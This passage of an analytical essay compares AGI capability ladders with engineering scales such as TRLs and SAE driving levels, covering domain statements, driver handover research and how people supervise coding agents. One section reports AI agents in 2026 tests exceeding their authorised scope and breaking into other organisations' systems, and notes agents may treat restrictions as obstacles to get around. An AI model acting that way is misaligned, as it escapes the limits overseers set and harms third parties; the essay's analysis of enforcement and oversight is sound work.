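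*Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, comes closest to a domain standard for general agents. It recommends that researchers place every claim of generality in a hierarchy of fields and tasks. They might then place one study of household robots under indoor object handling and another under navigating a house. At present they can describe both as evidence of general household ability. The hierarchy would help readers see which tasks a claim covers, but a domain also includes operating conditions such as lighting, since a robot that handles cups well in daylight may drop them in the dark.

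### Can a general system have a domain?

A developer might object that nobody can list everything a general system will encounter. An assistant may receive a poem, a contract in Turkish and a photograph of a broken boiler. If the developer excluded every kind of input it had not tested from the operational design domain, the system would no longer be general.

Car developers can't list everything either, as ISO admits. But they have a good idea of what makes driving harder, and they can measure much of it, such as the intensity of rain in millimetres per hour. We have no such unit for how unfamiliar a legal question is, and two questions that look alike to a customer may differ greatly in difficulty for a model. The objection is therefore much stronger for AI than for cars.

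One reply is to limit the system's actions rather than its inputs. Suppose a travel agent's AI assistant accepts any request in any language but may spend no more than €500 and buy only refundable tickets. Nobody has to predict what customers will ask, because a program can check the price and refund terms before each payment, just as a route planner can keep a car off every freeway. The limits can also depend on the stakes, so that the assistant books a train by itself but needs approval for a wedding venue.

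Restricting a system's permissions works well for limiting the damage when it is wrong, but it doesn't establish where a claim about its AGI level holds. A medical chatbot with no tools can still give advice that kills someone, and its narrow permissions don't indicate which medical questions it answers reliably. A level on the Google DeepMind ladder is a claim about competence, so the developer still has to state which kinds of task it tested and under what conditions.

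### When agents leave their permitted scope

Permissions also have to hold in practice. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had exceeded their authorised scope during tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's cases involved misconfigured tests, which suggests that the testers had not set the limits they intended.

In September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

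These events are evidence against defining a domain only through instructions to the agent. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes because they handled the closures incorrectly, not because they were trying to get past the cones. An agent that is trying to finish a task may treat a restriction as an obstacle and look for a way around it. Designers therefore need to enforce the limits with software that the agent can't change. They should also test the agent on tasks that are easier to complete by breaking the limits, which would be the equivalent of ISO's tests at the boundary.

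A defender of permissions could say that the enforcement failed but the idea is still sound. That is fair, and OpenAI's decision supports it, since the company apparently treated staying within scope as a condition of release. But on this view, a developer who can't keep its agent within a stated domain has to narrow the domain, as Waymo did, or keep the agent off the market.

Assigning GPT-6.1 Astra an AGI level would not have revealed the problem with it, because a system could outperform 99% of skilled programmers and still ignore the limits on where it may work.

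### A sample statement for a coding agent

Suppose a developer advertises a coding agent as "Expert" on the Google DeepMind ladder. A domain statement in the style of PAS 1883 might look like this, with invented details:

| Attribute | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model, harness and settings named in the test report | Any other combination |
| Tasks | Fixing faults and adding small features to web software in Python or JavaScript | Designing new systems, encryption, software for vehicles or medical devices |
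| Size | Jobs that take a skilled programmer up to four hours, in projects of up to 200,000 lines | Longer jobs or larger projects |
| Instructions | Written requests from named employees | Instructions that the agent finds in files or on web pages |
| Tools | Editing one project and running its tests on an isolated computer | Installing software, changing its own permissions |
| Data and network | The project's files and an approved code library | Customer records, passwords, the rest of the internet |
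| Stakes | Changes that a person can review and undo | Releasing software to customers, deleting data |
| Condition | Editing is allowed while the project's existing tests pass | After two failed repairs, the agent may only read files |

The statement also needs a rule for jobs that leave the domain. The agent stops, saves its work separately from the main project and tells a named employee what remains to be done. A program outside the agent's control blocks forbidden actions and records each attempt.

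Finally, the developer should give its evidence. It might report that the agent completed 460 of 500 private test jobs inside the domain. It might also report that, in another 300 jobs designed to draw the agent outside the domain, the agent attempted a forbidden action twice and the program blocked both attempts.

The word "Expert" conveys almost none of this. A customer who wanted help with a payroll system written in COBOL, an older programming language, could see from the statement that the developer had not tested the agent for that work. A developer that claimed a general level would need similar statements for law, translation, accounting and many other fields, or have to admit which of them it had not tested.

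Some rows are much easier to enforce than others. A program can block internet access or changes to the agent's permissions, but it can't always tell when a small repair has turned into redesigning a whole system. For that row, the customer could ask an experienced programmer to check a random sample of finished jobs each week and count how many included kinds of work the developer never tested the agent on.

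## The human handover problem and the level some carmakers skipped

Unlike a coding agent, which can stop and wait for an employee when it reaches the limits of its domain, a car on a motorway usually has to keep moving. At SAE level 3, it therefore issues a request to intervene, and the person inside has to take over. Until then they may read or watch a film, but not sleep. Fernández Llorca describes the driver at level 3 as assisting the system, whereas at levels 1 and 2 the system assists the driver.

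### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before anyone sold such a car. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. The operators must also monitor the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

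Monitoring erodes the skill that a takeover requires. Someone who controls a plant by hand every day can move it to a new setting with a few small adjustments. After a long period of watching a computer do it, the same person may overcorrect, so that the output swings back and forth around the target. They also can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged the controls. Takeovers happen when something is already wrong, so they require more skill than usual. Bainbridge mentions a worry that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

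Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A person who suddenly has to take over has very little information to act on.

Close monitoring would help, but people are bad at it. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A control system may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. The best automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get so little practice.

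Bainbridge's five-page paper argues from other people's studies and concerns trained operators. Her argument applies more strongly to car owners, who have no simulator or instructor. But most of them still drive by hand for part of every trip, so a feature that works only in traffic jams is unlikely to erode their skills much.

### How long drivers take

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people travel along a simulated motorway at 70 mph in an automated car. The participants either watched the road or read a magazine until the car prompted them to take over, when there was no emergency. The median response took about 4.6 seconds when they were watching and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Individual responses ranged from about 2 seconds to almost 26. At 70 mph, a car covers about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and about 800 metres in 26.

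These drivers were under no time pressure, so the slowest response does not represent a crash. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Response times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer.

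This last result is one reason why the average is a poor safety margin. Suppose drivers take 4 seconds on average to respond when they are watching the road, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and 8 seconds when they are absorbed in a film, with a standard deviation of 4. The car gives them 10 seconds. If the times follow a log-normal curve, which has the long right-hand tail typical of response times, about 1.5% of the drivers watching the road respond too late, compared with about 24% of the film watchers. The average has only doubled, but the share of late drivers is about 16 times as large. An engineer who looked only at averages would approve both cases, because both averages are below the limit.

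A designer needs to know how long the slowest driver in a thousand or more takes to respond, and an experiment with 26 people can't measure that. Laboratory times are probably too short, since participants expect a request to take over, while a car owner may go months without one. Experiments also typically stop timing when a driver touches the controls, which may be well before they understand the traffic around them.

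### Google, Ford and Volvo

Google had its own employees test a freeway feature in Lexus cars on their way to work. Fortune (2015) dates the trial to 2012, while Dave (2017), in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, dates the filmed tests to 2013. The volunteers had signed forms promising to pay attention and knew they were on camera. Waymo (2016) reports that one of them turned around at 65 mph to look for a laptop on the back seat. Videos the company showed reporters in 2017 included people napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at up to 56 mph.

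John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, said such users found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". Google had seen the feature as a quick way to get a product on the market, but according to Krafcik, it decided a couple of days after the napping incident to develop only technology that needed no human intervention. Its monthly report for October 2015, quoted by Inverse, attributed the difficulty to human nature, saying that people trust a technology quickly once they see it work and then find it difficult to "dip in and out of the task of driving".

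Google had told its volunteers to watch the road at all times, which is the driver's role at level 2. The trial is direct evidence against relying on supervision at level 2, but only indirect evidence against level 3, where the user is allowed to look away. That indirect evidence is still strong, because a user allowed to watch a film will hardly know more about the traffic than one told to watch it. But Google published anecdotes rather than the share of volunteers who misbehaved.

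Ford announced in 2016 that it would build level 4 cars with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021. The next year Bloomberg reported that Ford's engineers had dozed off while monitoring test cars, and that alarms, vibrating seats and a second engineer had not kept them awake. Raj Nair, Ford's head of product development, said the company was avoiding level 3 because it had no good solution to the handover problem. Volvo also planned to skip the level. Trent Victor, one of its safety specialists, told *The Verge* in 2016 that Volvo wanted a car that would stop itself safely if its driver did not respond.

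Ford did not keep to this plan. In October 2022 it withdrew from Argo AI, which was developing its level 4 system, and moved the money to level 2 and level 3 features. It did so because it had concluded that profitable level 4 cars at scale were a long way off, not because the handover problem had been solved.

### Mercedes sells level 3

By contrast, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot met the international requirements for level 3 in December 2021 and went on sale in Germany in May 2022. European buyers paid €5,000 to €7,000 for three years, and American customers later paid $2,500 a year, according to Fortune (2024).

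When Drive Pilot prompts the user to take over, they have 10 seconds to do so. A reporter for Good Morning America who tried it described flashing red lights, increasingly loud beeping and a tug from the seat belt. If the user still doesn't respond, the car brakes to a stop and alerts the emergency services.

Drive Pilot worked only in a narrow domain. SlashGear's *We Tried Mercedes' Self-Driving Electric Car That You Can Buy Today* describes a system that needed daylight, decent weather and a divided highway that Mercedes had already mapped. Its replacement works in far more places but is at a lower level:

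| | Drive Pilot, Germany | Drive Pilot, United States | MB.Drive features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE level | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Top speed | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | About 40 mph (64 km/h) | Hands-free at up to 130 km/h in Germany and 85 mph (137 km/h) in the US |
| Where it works | Approved motorways | Approved highways in California and Nevada | Motorways and city streets, though hands-free only on certain motorways |
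| May the driver look away? | Yes, until the car asks for help | Yes, until the car asks for help | No |

In 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class and EQS. The company cited lukewarm demand and high production costs, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. WardsAuto also cites the difficulty of getting approval state by state in the US. auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr* reports that the hardware lacked the computing power to go even 5 km/h faster than 95 km/h. In November 2026 Jörg Burzer, the company's chief technology officer, said that a carmaker that is "too early" has to find out what customers really want.

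Reports differ on whether Mercedes has given up on level 3, but "paused" is more accurate than "abandoned". Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* describes a plan to skip the level and sell level 4 cars some time after 2030. But Auto.cz reports that Mercedes had announced a new level 3 version for speeds up to 130 km/h, and that its head of driver assistance confirmed in June that the company was not abandoning the level. It also reports that in October Burzer himself called such a version a possible step in the next few years, without giving a date.

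Other carmakers have also retreated from level 3. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its system from the updated 7 Series because demand is too low to make it profitable, and that Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025 because of cost, the complexity of validation and limited consumer interest.

None of these companies said its customers had failed to take over. Drive Pilot's withdrawal is evidence that people would not pay much for a system they could rarely use, not that Bainbridge was right about them. Still, the handover helps explain why the domain was so narrow. The car must drive safely for the 10 seconds it gives the user to take over, during which it travels about 170 metres at 60 km/h and 360 metres at 130 km/h. A faster car must detect trouble much further ahead or deal with it alone. According to WardsAuto, a level 3 car also needs backup systems for steering, braking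 and power, which Mercedes can omit at level 2. The manufacturer therefore pays for much of what a level 4 car needs, but the customer must still stay awake to take over.

### A critique of the definition

In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (2019), Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, the engineer behind the 1978 scale, objected that SAE's definition of level 3 expects the user to respond appropriately to a request to take over, although the user may be unable to do so in the time available. They examined ways to repair the definition, including letting the system act by itself when the user does not take over. Fernández Llorca cites their paper for several well-known gaps in the SAE levels, including what should happen when nobody responds.

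J3016 partly addresses the handover problem. It requires a level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after requesting a takeover, but "several seconds" would have been too short for the slowest people in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator. J3016 also allows, but does not require, a function that stops the car in its lane if the user does nothing. UN Regulation 157 does require an automatic stop.

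Adding a compulsory stop makes level 3 safer but harder to distinguish from level 4, where the system handles the fallback itself. The remaining difference is mostly how safely the car stops. A level 3 car may halt in a live lane, whereas a level 4 car should reach a place or state with less risk of a crash. Volvo's proposal to stop the car when its driver did not respond was essentially level 3 with a compulsory stop, labelled as a higher level.

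Fernández Llorca would rather improve the SAE levels than start again. He thinks responsibility at level 3 should be shared, and calls the level a "perhaps necessary, but not desirable" step towards higher automation. Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues (2023), in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, also treat the transfer of control as the distinctive challenge of level 3, though not as a reason to drop the level. It is doubtful that level 3 is a necessary step, at least for robotaxis, since Waymo runs a level 4 service and never sold a level 3 car.

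### When the middle step is the worst

J3016's levels are numbered from 0 to 5, so they look like stages to build in order, although J3016 does not require building level 3 before level 4. A company that follows the numbering may spend years on a level that is worse than the ones before and after it.

The same can happen with AI, even when each version is more accurate than the last. Suppose three successive systems each process 1,000 invoices:

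| System | Errors it makes | Share that a clerk catches | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Second version | 40 | 25% | 30 |
| Third version | 10 | No clerk | 10 |

The clerk checks the first version carefully because it is often wrong. The second is usually right, so the clerk stops looking closely and more errors get through. The numbers are invented, and with a more attentive clerk the second version would be the best choice for now. But they show why one can't infer the safety of a person and a machine together from the machine's level. Each version would rank at least as high as the one before on the Google DeepMind ladder. In the scheme of Feng, McDonald and Zhang, the risk arises when the user becomes an approver, who hears from the agent only occasionally and may know little about the work when asked to judge it.

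### How people supervise agents

To study how people supervise agents, Anthropic analysed records of its coding agent, Claude Code, and of other companies' agents that use its models for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions.

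That looks like the growing trust that worried Google, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is the agent's work between two user messages.) Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking each step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, and it would be much better supervision than that of a driver who falls asleep. But interruption rates don't measure how many errors users caught or missed, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

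In a separate post in March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Either most requests are harmless, or people click without reading, much as Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without noticing the numbers. Anthropic was concerned enough about approval fatigue to build a program that decides many of these requests for users.

An employer could find out by planting a few bad requests and counting how many the reviewers approve. Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a system if someone makes it fail artificially. Airport scanners avoid this problem by occasionally adding a picture of a fake weapon to the image of a bag and revealing the test as soon as the screener responds. Reviewers who know about such tests have a reason to stay alert without blaming the agent for the planted requests.

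People do check carefully when they expect mistakes. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they read every line. The early-2025 tools were wrong far more often than today's, so the trial can't show whether the same programmers would be as careful now.

The volume of code is another obstacle. Faros AI reported in 2025 that teams with high AI use merged 98% more code changes than teams with low use, while the time spent in review rose by 91%. These are correlations, and they come from a company that sells software for managing programmers. But if agents write code faster than people can read it, reviewers must either let the queue grow or read less carefully.

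People may also fail to develop the skills needed for review. In a 2026 trial for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar code library, half of them with AI help. Those with help scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The quiz came straight after a short task, so it is weak evidence about a whole career, but the result fits the worry about a generation of operators who have never run the plant by hand.

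### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

*AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentary on a software blog, applies Bainbridge's observations to office workers who monitor AI agents. Much of her argument carries over. People lose practice, find it hard to keep watching a system that nearly always works, and may have to judge decisions that were left to the computer because it can consider more than they can.

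But Bainbridge also found that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time, and most agents can give them time. An agent that needs help with a spreadsheet, for example, can wait for days. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, and people had no 10-second limit for responding. Many agent mistakes, unlike a collision, can also be undone, for example by restoring an earlier version of a file. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions of agents on its platform were irreversible, though it used Claude to make that estimate.

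Some of the 0.8% will matter a great deal. In a million actions, that is 8,000, which could include payments, deleted records and emails to customers. Pausing also doesn't help if nobody notices a problem, or if the agent has already passed an error on to other systems.

Bainbridge's advice for plants depends on how quickly a failure develops and how much it costs to stop. It transfers to agents quite well:

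| Situation | Her advice for a plant | A similar rule for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically | The agent saves its work and waits |
| The process can be left for several minutes | A person can work out what is happening and shut it down | A bank transfer stays on hold until an employee has read the reasons for it |
| Failure takes only seconds | Install a reliable automatic response, or don't build the plant if the cost of failure is unacceptable | Separate software blocks the action, or the agent gets no access to the system |

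She adds that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. For a coding agent, this could mean submitting ten small changes with explanations instead of one change of 5,000 lines. The company would lose some speed, but the reviewer would have a realistic chance of finding the mistake.

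## Can a ladder work without a defined end product?

People who use a maturity ladder need something fixed to measure progress against. The designer of a chemical plant can specify what the finished plant must produce and how safely, but nobody has written a comparable description of AGI.

### A rating belongs to a use

GAO's *Appendix VIII* describes a technology at TRL 9 as part of a product and working in its intended environment. Because the environment has to be the intended one, an engineer can't rate a device without knowing what it is for. A complete rating would read "this design is at TRL 9 for this use, in these conditions".

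Space agencies apply this rule when a project reuses old equipment, which engineers call heritage. Under NASA's guidance, equipment that has dropped from TRL 9 to TRL 5 may go back up to TRL 6 or 7 after further analysis, but it is no longer at TRL 9. ECSS has finer rules for a technology at TRL 7 to 9 that moves to a new environment:

| New environment | Level after the move |
|---|---|
| No harsher than the old one | Unchanged |
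| No harsher in the conditions that matter most, but otherwise outside what engineers assessed | TRL 5 or 6 |
| Outside what engineers assessed even in the conditions that matter most | TRL 4 at most |

Suppose a camera has flown for years, and cold affects it more than any other condition. On an identical mission it stays at TRL 9. On a mission that is no colder but shakes the camera harder, it drops to TRL 5 or 6. On a much colder mission it is at TRL 4 at best, even though the camera itself is unchanged.

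*From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017), a history of the scale, concludes that a technology has several TRLs at once because it has several applications. Héder argues that a rating for information technology also needs a date. His example is SHA-1, which computes a short fingerprint for a file so that people can detect forgeries. By 2015, finding two inputs with the same fingerprint cost only about $100,000 in rented computing, so engineers considered the method obsolete. SHA-1 had not changed, but attackers had much more computing power than when it was new. The scale has no level for a proven technology that people can no longer trust.

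### What happened in European research funding

The European Union has applied TRLs to research that had no particular product in common. In 2011 an expert group on industrial technologies recommended using the scale throughout the EU's research funding, and the European Commission wrote it into many parts of Horizon 2020. The programme's plans for paper-based electronics, for example, called for projects starting at TRL 3 and aiming for TRL 5.

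The group's members came from large industries, many of which supplied space agencies and armed forces and already used TRLs in that work. Those buyers had handbooks explaining how to assess each level. According to Héder, the Commission's documents gave only short definitions, such as "technology validated in relevant environment", and most fields outside space and weapons had no guidelines for applying them. A nanotechnology laboratory had to decide which environment was relevant, which would differ between a coating for ships and one for pills.

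EARTO (2014), an association of European research and technology organisations, warned that without adequate definitions the TRL scale was open to interpretation and could hinder communication. EURAXESS, an EU website for researchers, says the TRL is "self-declared" and may differ between sectors.

EARTO also objected that the scale assumes steady progress. A technology in pilot production may have to go back to the laboratory because of a flaw that makes it hard to manufacture. If its grant covers only the higher levels, the money could stop when the project most needs research.

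The top of the scale also caused confusion. The expert group treated progress to TRL 9 as the path from idea to market, but a technology can work perfectly in service and still have no buyers. Australia's renewable energy agency addresses this with a separate index of commercial readiness, which runs from a hypothetical business proposition to an asset that banks will readily finance.

The cost of a level also depends on the product. One Horizon 2020 scheme offered at most €3 million to take a technology from TRL 6 to TRL 9. That might be enough for a small software company, but it would not be enough for an aircraft maker. At Boeing, most projects had committed less than 10% of their total funds by TRL 6.

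Héder worked from public documents, and hardly any Horizon 2020 projects had finished when he wrote, so he identifies risks but doesn't measure harm. EARTO's members compete for the grants and had an interest in the rules. But neither wanted to abandon the scale. Héder thought it could give Europe a common vocabulary and encourage testing, and EARTO thought it could help judge proposals if the Commission adapted it.

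One of EARTO's examples of a successful adaptation is the US Department of Health and Human Services' version of the nine levels for medical products. A finished drug is easy to recognise because regulators have approved it for a stated disease, an advantage that Horizon 2020 lacked.

### What the AGI ladders leave open

Morris and colleagues chose to describe a path to AGI rather than a single endpoint. OpenAI's top level is an AI that can do the work of an organisation, which could mean a bakery, a court or an army. Neither scheme specifies who will use the finished system, for which tasks or under what conditions. ECSS's rules depend on comparing a new use with the one for which the rating was given, so nobody could apply them to an AGI level.

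In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Without these, no test result could show that the claims are wrong. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Brockman's prediction that people would look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about that time. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that AGI was now more of a mission-level concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026).

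*Pathways to AGI* (2026) adds that many definitions of AGI come from the companies that build the models, and that each company's definition becomes tied to what its best model can do. If a company defines the finished product after building it, the product will almost certainly meet the definition.

The consultancy Forrester also declared that AGI had arrived, but it used a definition it had published 13 months earlier. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Astra "just barely" meets the self-learning criterion for the first of several stages, because what it learns disappears at the end of a run. Forrester both wrote the ladder and graded Astra, so its verdict has little authority. But readers can compare the verdict with criteria written before Astra came out, and argue that it is wrong.

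### The case for doing without a product

Two of the three engineering ladders were defined without a finished product. A CMMI appraiser looks for the same practices whether a team writes payroll or missile software. J3016 defined level 5 when no one had built a level 5 car.

TRLs began partly as a way to develop technology without a defined end product. According to Héder, large programmes such as Apollo had determined what technology NASA developed. In 1989 three NASA officials proposed that some technologies should also go ahead before any mission asked for them, and they needed a scale to measure each one's progress. The level a mission required depended on the type of technology. Electronics could fly at level 5, after ground tests, but propulsion had to reach at least level 6 and preferably 7. Researchers could therefore take a device most of the way up the ladder before anyone knew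 which spacecraft would carry it.

People also rate human ability without specifying a job. A school-leaving certificate is useful to a bank, a hospital and a shop, although the examiners didn't know where the pupil would work. AGI could be rated in the same way. If its designers had to list every use in advance, they would end up with a large bundle of narrow systems, and the ability to handle unlisted tasks would not be counted. A ladder with several stages also lets people who disagree about the endpoint agree that a system has passed a given stage, which helps a government that wants early warning.

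These arguments show that a ladder doesn't need a finished product, but each example has something else that stays fixed. CMMI has its required practices, J3016 has the task of driving, NASA's researchers all knew their devices would operate in space, and a school has a syllabus.

### A well-educated adult as the anchor

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed proposal for measuring AGI against a person. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". Its tests are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built over a century from the results of many different tests.

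Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10% of an overall score. A score of 100% means AGI. They gave GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, the following scores:

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typing errors | 6% | 10% |
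| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Keeping track of information during a task | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining what it learned yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images | 0% | 4% |
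| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of the 30-point gain came from images and sound, where GPT-4 had scored zero. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) names visual processing and continual learning (the ability to keep acquiring new knowledge) as the biggest remaining challenges.

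These scores are from October 2025 and don't describe current systems. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can score a newer model by hand, using the best tests available at the time, because the definition is a collection of task descriptions. The definition therefore doesn't go out of date when a particular benchmark does. But two graders may give the same system different scores, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave readers to judge whether a grader was reasonable.

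Hendrycks and colleagues admit that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to about 51%. The weights affect scores below the AGI threshold but not the threshold itself, because a system that has mastered all ten abilities gets 100% under any weights. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired because it remembers nothing, so they recommend publishing all ten results.

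Memory also raises the question of which workarounds should count. Hendrycks and colleagues call pasting yesterday's notes into today's conversation a "contortion" that hides a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues would give a system credit for its built-in tools. An AI with a good built-in note-taking tool might therefore pass Burnell's memory test but fail Hendrycks's.

The well-educated adult is also more capable than the name suggests. Sample questions ask for the molecular shape of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many graduates could answer neither. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents mastery of every tested area rather than a college degree. Their examples are in English and not culturally neutral, so the adult's education is also specific to a language and culture.

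### What would count as a failed claim

One way to compare these anchors is to ask what evidence would prove a developer wrong:

| Anchor | Example | The claim fails if | Cost to an AGI scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | TRL | The system misses a requirement under the conditions of its stated use | A separate rating for each use |
| Role | J3016 | A person still has to do work that the level gives to the machine | A separate rating for each kind of work |
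| Process | CMMI | The organisation doesn't follow the required practices | Low, but the rating describes the developer |
| Reference person | Hendrycks and colleagues | The system can't do a listed task that the person can do | Agreement on the person and the tasks, and people to test |

Failure is clearest when a ladder is tied to a specific product. If a developer claims that an AI can check English leases and it misses too many unfair clauses, the claim is false. That result is little evidence of how well the AI can check Scottish leases and no evidence of how well it can prepare tax returns, so a ladder tied to a product is more useful to a buyer than to someone who wants to know whether AGI has arrived.

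When a level describes a system's role, the evidence for or against a claimed level depends on how the scheme defines its levels. J3016 levels follow from what the designers intended, so a crash doesn't refute one, but an instruction in the manual to watch the road would refute a claim of level 3. An AI scheme could be stricter and count how often people intervene. Under that scheme, if a developer says that an agent handles refunds alone but the customer's staff correct one refund in five, the agent does not have that role. This works for jobs with clear duties, but showing that a system can hold one role doesn't show that it can hold others.

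A process rating would be the easiest to introduce, but it can't support a claim of AGI, because a company could test and document its work perfectly and still produce a mediocre model.

That leaves the reference person, which suits AGI best because the idea has always involved a comparison with humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge AGI claims, rates the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues highly because it uses established tests and specifies the reference person precisely. The paper also finds their definition ambiguous about whether a system qualifies if it can do the tasks only when someone prompts it.

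Morris and colleagues already compare systems with people, but with different people for each task. A system has to match the median translator at translation and the median accountant at accounting, a combination that no human has. Hendrycks and colleagues reject such a "superhuman aggregate". A system could therefore meet their definition but be too poor at specialised work to count as Competent AGI. Another could outperform the median professional on most tasks, which might be enough for Competent AGI, but fail their definition because it remembers nothing from one day to the next.

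The choice between the two standards made no difference for the systems of 2025. The writer Benjamin Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that a 2025 update of "Levels of AGI" still placed AI at Emerging, not Competent, and GPT-5 was far below 100%. As systems improve, the standards are more likely to give different answers, so a scheme's designers should choose between them before a developer has a reason to prefer one.

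The well-educated adult is the better standard for a general level because a single failed task, such as forgetting a name overnight, is enough to disprove a claim that an AI has reached it. Nobody has to decide what share of failures is acceptable. But the level would be a poor guide to how much useful work an AI can do. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation, and a hospital would learn little from hearing that an AI matches an excellent student's knowledge of chemistry and history.

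A developer could meet both needs with two dated claims. It might state that in November 2026 its system, with a named harness, passed every task in all ten abilities, and that it was at TRL 7 for checking English leases. A single failed memory test would be enough for an outsider to refute the general claim, and a law firm could refute the specific one by testing the system on old leases.
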